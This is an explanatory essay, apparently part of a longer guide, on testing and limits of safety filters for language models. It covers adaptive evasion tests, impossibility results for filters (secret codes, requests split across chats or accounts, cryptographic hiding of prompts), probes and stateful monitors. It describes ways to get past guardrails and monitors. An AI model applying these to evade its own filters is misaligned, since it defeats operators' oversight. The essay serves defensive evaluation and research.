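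A fixed test set has the same inputs each time, so it is useful for comparing filters and checking that an update hasn't broken anything. Its weakness is that developers adjust their filters to it, and public test questions can end up in a classifier's training data. Both Chinese documents call for monthly updates to the question banks, which should reduce this problem if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

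*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 85.3% overall (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%). It scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Young suggests that the classifiers had encountered some of the public prompts in training, which could explain the gap.

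The three scores imply that about one prompt in ten was new, or roughly 145, which is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large gap. But the new prompts may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show how much was due to memorisation. The narrow confidence interval around the overall score didn't reveal the problem, because it covers only the uncertainty from drawing more prompts of the same kinds in the same proportions. An operator can't use it to judge how a filter would perform on a kind of prompt that the test left out.

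Fixed tests of excessive refusal can be just as unrepresentative. *SSP-Bench* compared models' scores on XSTest, one such test, with their scores on newly generated questions. The correlation was weakly negative (−0.16), so a high score on XSTest did not predict a high score on the new questions.

Testers can make a fixed set harder to memorise by keeping the words and generating new spellings for every run. For reordering, they only need to reshuffle the letters. The results remain comparable because each run uses the same procedure, although developers can still adjust a filter to that procedure. In *TRACE*, the classifiers' scores varied with the kind of disguise, and they had more difficulty recognising encoded prompts. New examples of one disguise therefore do not replace tests of others.

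In an adaptive test, the tester changes the inputs in response to the filter's behaviour. Wang, Ji and colleagues list attacks ranging from handwritten prompts to programs that revise each prompt based on the previous result. Such a search can find weaknesses that nobody thought of when writing a fixed set of inputs, as Ablove and colleagues' search did. The result depends heavily on the tester's skill, information and patience, so two adaptive tests are comparable only if these are similar.

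The report of an adaptive test should therefore state how many people took part, what they knew, what feedback they received and how many attempts they made. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of one serious evasion in 198,000 attempts is much more informative than saying that testers got past the system. Showing how the success rate rises with the number of attempts is better still. Suppose a tester tries to get 50 listed words past the cookery site's filter, with up to 20 attempts for each, and gets 10 through on the first attempt and a total of 30 by the last. The success rate is 20% for a single attempt and 60% for a persistent user. An operator needs the lower rate to estimate how much casual evasion the filter stops, and the higher rate to judge what would happen if somebody shared the successful spellings.

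Most operators should use both kinds of test. They can run the fixed set after every change to the filter and the adaptive test less often, since it takes more work. Any spelling that gets through in the adaptive test should be added to the fixed set, so that a later update doesn't let it through again. If the developers just add those spellings to the blocklist, the filter will pass the enlarged fixed set without getting any better at recognising other disguised words. To find out whether it has improved, the tester has to repeat the adaptive test with words and spellings that the developers haven't seen.

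## What a text filter cannot guarantee

A test covers only the disguises somebody thought to try, so whether any filter could catch every disguise is a theoretical question. The answer depends on what a disguise leaves unchanged.

### Changes that leave a signature intact

Suppose a filter lists a word w and compares signatures. It catches an altered version T(w) exactly when

S(T(w)) = S(w),

where S is the signature and T is the alteration. A letter-count signature meets this condition for every rearrangement of a word's letters, but not for a replaced letter.

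A signature that records less about a word still matches after more kinds of alteration, but it also matches more harmless words. The table shows this for "listen".

| What the signature records | What can change without affecting it | Innocent words it also matches |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, last letter and counts of the inner letters | Order of the inner letters | None in ordinary English |
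| Counts of all letters | Order of all letters | "silent", "enlist", "tinsel" |
| Which positions share a letter | Which letter stands for which | "orange", "simply" and every other six-letter word with no repeated letter |
| Number of letters | Everything else | Every six-letter word |

The third signature would catch "listen" in any code that swaps each letter for a fixed substitute, but it would flag too many ordinary words to be usable. A secret code can also replace a word with an unrelated one of a different length. For any two texts, some reversible code turns one into the other, so a signature that no such code could change would have to be the same for every text. A filter that used it would have to block everything or nothing.

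A filter can still guarantee facts about the letters in a text. The cookery site can ensure that no answer contains a whole word with the same letters as "marmalade", but a reader may understand an answer to mean marmalade anyway.

### Secret codes and split requests

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reached the same all-or-nothing conclusion about filters that judge meaning. Their argument about output filters has three premises:

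1. If a text is disallowed, a reversibly transformed version is also disallowed when the recipient can reverse the transformation.
2. The model can apply any transformation that the user describes.
3. The filter examines only the answer and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse.

The filter must therefore allow every answer or none. Suppose a visitor and the model have agreed that "The kettle is on" means "We sell marmalade". The filter receives only a harmless remark about a kettle. Since any sentence could have such a hidden meaning, a filter that must never pass a disallowed meaning would have to block every sentence.

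The argument is valid, but it sets a very strict standard. By the same reasoning, a library would have to remove every novel, because somebody might have a codebook that turns it into something forbidden. An operator who accepts a small error rate can reasonably assume that most remarks about kettles are not coded messages. The argument rules out a guarantee, but it can't be used to estimate how often a filter will fail.

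A codebook that pairs particular sentences is of little use to someone who wants to learn something new, because they would need to know the answer already to write the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a user normally needs a transformation that works on any text, such as encryption.

Glukhov and colleagues base their argument about input filters on Rice's theorem. It shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can decide which ones do. Messages to a model can contain programs, so no input filter can always predict the result of following them. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem technically applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. Virus scanners are still useful, even though they can't detect every virus.

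Their other argument needs no code. A visitor could ask the cookery site how to soften orange peel, how to tell when a jam has set and how to sterilise jars, each in a separate chat. All three answers are allowed, and together they explain how to make marmalade. A filter that checks one chat at a time cannot detect the combination. This works only if the visitor already knows how the parts fit together and the parts are large enough to be informative, since someone who collected an answer one letter at a time would need to know it already.

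An operator can get a much stronger guarantee by returning only answers that a person has already approved. Glukhov and colleagues note that restrictions of this kind reduce the model to little more than a large lookup table. The operator would still have to consider what a sequence of approved answers could convey.

### A filter with less computing power

Encrypted text usually looks nothing like ordinary writing, so a statistical test may catch it. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that hidden content can, in principle, look completely normal.

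Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but opening the message sealed inside takes a chosen amount of computation, and using more computers at once doesn't speed this up much. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography, but nobody has proved either.

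The result also requires the filter to run much faster than the model. Under these conditions, no input filter for some models can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because only the model has enough time to recover the hidden request.

The gap in computing power between a filter and the model it protects is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes external filters as working under tight limits on time and computation because they have to decide quickly. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, which, at about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading models it might protect.

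The model in the proof is less realistic because it has a special mode in which it looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instructions inside. The researchers call this behaviour "stylized". They argue that a regulator or other outside body would want a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for instance, an attacker stole over 60 million dollars through a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum contracts.

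The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is stronger than the theorem supports. Ball and colleagues proved only that some models have such holes. Their result gives no false-positive rate or recall for any real service, and it has little bearing on a visitor who types "mramalade". It assumes that innocent prompts vary widely, so it does not cover a service that accepts only a short list of fixed questions.

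A separate theorem covers output filters and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm becomes apparent only when somebody acts on them, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. The researchers agree that an output filter is easy to build if the harm is easy to recognise in the text itself. The theorem therefore does not rule out a filter that finds a product name in an answer.

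Rewriting prompts before the model receives them doesn't restore the guarantee either. Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that edit text, if the hidden content can survive the kinds of edits the filter makes.

The theorems only partly support the conclusion that filtering needs about as much computation as the model itself, along with access to the model's internals. They show that weaker filters outside the model can't provide a guarantee, but not that a stronger filter with access would succeed.

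### Limits on what models can decode

One reply is that a model can't apply every transformation a user describes. A code that defeats the filter is useless if the model can't work with it or gives worse answers when using it.

The evidence for this reply is getting weaker. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported that getting past a model's safeguards generally made its answers less useful. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average performance loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. They advised developers not to rely on this loss.

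Giving models tools weakens the reply further. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues accepted that many models made too many mistakes to satisfy their premise, but expected models that could run code to come closer. In the test of invisible characters described earlier, models followed hidden instructions far more often when they could use Python, which fits this prediction. A cookery assistant doesn't need to run code, so its operator can remove that ability with little loss.

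### Giving the filter the model's resources

An operator can also close the gap in computing power between the filter and the model by using a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues' theorem about input filters assumes this gap, so it would not apply to such a filter, but their theorem about output filters does not assume it.

Glukhov and colleagues' all-or-nothing result assumes that the filter examines only the answer, and they accept that it does not cover filters that read the whole conversation. A visitor normally has to explain a code to the model before the model can use it, so these filters receive the explanation too. This is one reason why classifiers that judge the prompt and answer together do better. Unpredictable programs and split requests remain problems even when the filter reads the whole conversation.

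The main objection to checking every exchange with a comparably capable model is that it could double the cost of a service, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates. The paper tests a cheaper way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A small probe on the answering model first scores each prompt. If the score is very high or very low, the probe's decision stands. Otherwise, a separate language model decides.

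This combination missed fewer harmful prompts than the language model did alone, while using that model for less than 10% of prompts. But a disguised prompt never reaches the language model if the probe confidently scores it as harmless.

Ball and colleagues also point out that if the filter is as powerful as the model, the operator needs some reason to trust the filter more. Training the filter for a single task may provide that reason, but a filter built from the same model could share the model's weaknesses.

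### Reading the model's internal state

Both impossibility arguments concern filters outside the model. Glukhov and colleagues explicitly say their results don't cover methods that monitor the model's internal states, such as probes. A probe may benefit from the model's ability to decode a disguised message.

The strongest evidence is the low evasion rate of the combined probe and classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested. In a separate comparison on about 7,000 saved exchanges from testers, a probe that used every layer of the model let about 1.4% of attempts succeed, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The testers could not adapt these saved attempts to the probe, so attackers who could adapt would probably succeed more often.

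*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) found that probes on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, had F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. The probes had fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the model. It left resistance to deliberate evasion for future work.

Probes can also be less reliable than these scores suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly outperformed word-based detection on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. An operator who installed such a probe without testing it on their own traffic could interrupt many innocent users.

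Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts also performed poorly on long ones. Averaging all token scores dilutes a small harmful passage, much as a long message dilutes one scrambled word. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped. Google has put probes informed by this work into its Gemini service, but the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The impossibility proofs do not cover a monitor with access to internal states, but that access does not prove that the monitor works.

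### Linking repeated attempts

The remaining reply is that a service doesn't have to judge each message separately. It can look for a series of failed attempts by someone searching for a spelling that gets through, or a series of related questions from someone splitting a request across messages.

Letter-count signatures can help link a visitor's repeated attempts to find a spelling that passes the filter. Five different arrangements of the letters in "marmalade" within ten minutes are better evidence of evasion than one misspelling, which may be a mistake. However, a person with dyslexia might also spell a word several ways.

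Related questions are harder to link because they may share no words. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors checking one prompt at a time tend to miss requests split across several prompts, while defences that keep a history show promise.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links activity across accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups requests with similar meanings. When a group accumulates enough moderate scores, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they form one harmful project. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught split-up cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught some ordinary evasion attempts,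 because testers reused variations of the same method on several accounts.

The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at the larger ratio, about 1% of conversations were harmful. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, so it may be smaller on a real service.

Linking also fails if people can open new accounts that the service can't connect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analysed an ideal monitor with a complete record of requests and exact information about what each answer would provide. Without retries, its success depends on how innocent users behave. If innocent users return under recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, the monitor can be stricter with new accounts. If innocent users also arrive under new accounts,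 blocking more attacks means blocking more innocent users too.

Even in the favourable case, a filter offers no guarantee if the attacker can retry. The attacker learns something about what gets through from each decision, while the service never finds out whether it was right to block a request. Sun and colleagues proved that if the service must block only a small share of innocent requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as retries increase.

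They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks, using 11,393 innocent requests for the same information or code that an attacker would need. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences had not encountered before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

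Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably, making new accounts harder to obtain, or controlling how people can use the answers. These measures add information or restrictions that text analysis cannot supply, but stronger identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users. A bank's assistant already deals with verified customers, but the cookery site would have to start asking visitors to identify themselves, which is hard to justify for the sake of blocking one word.
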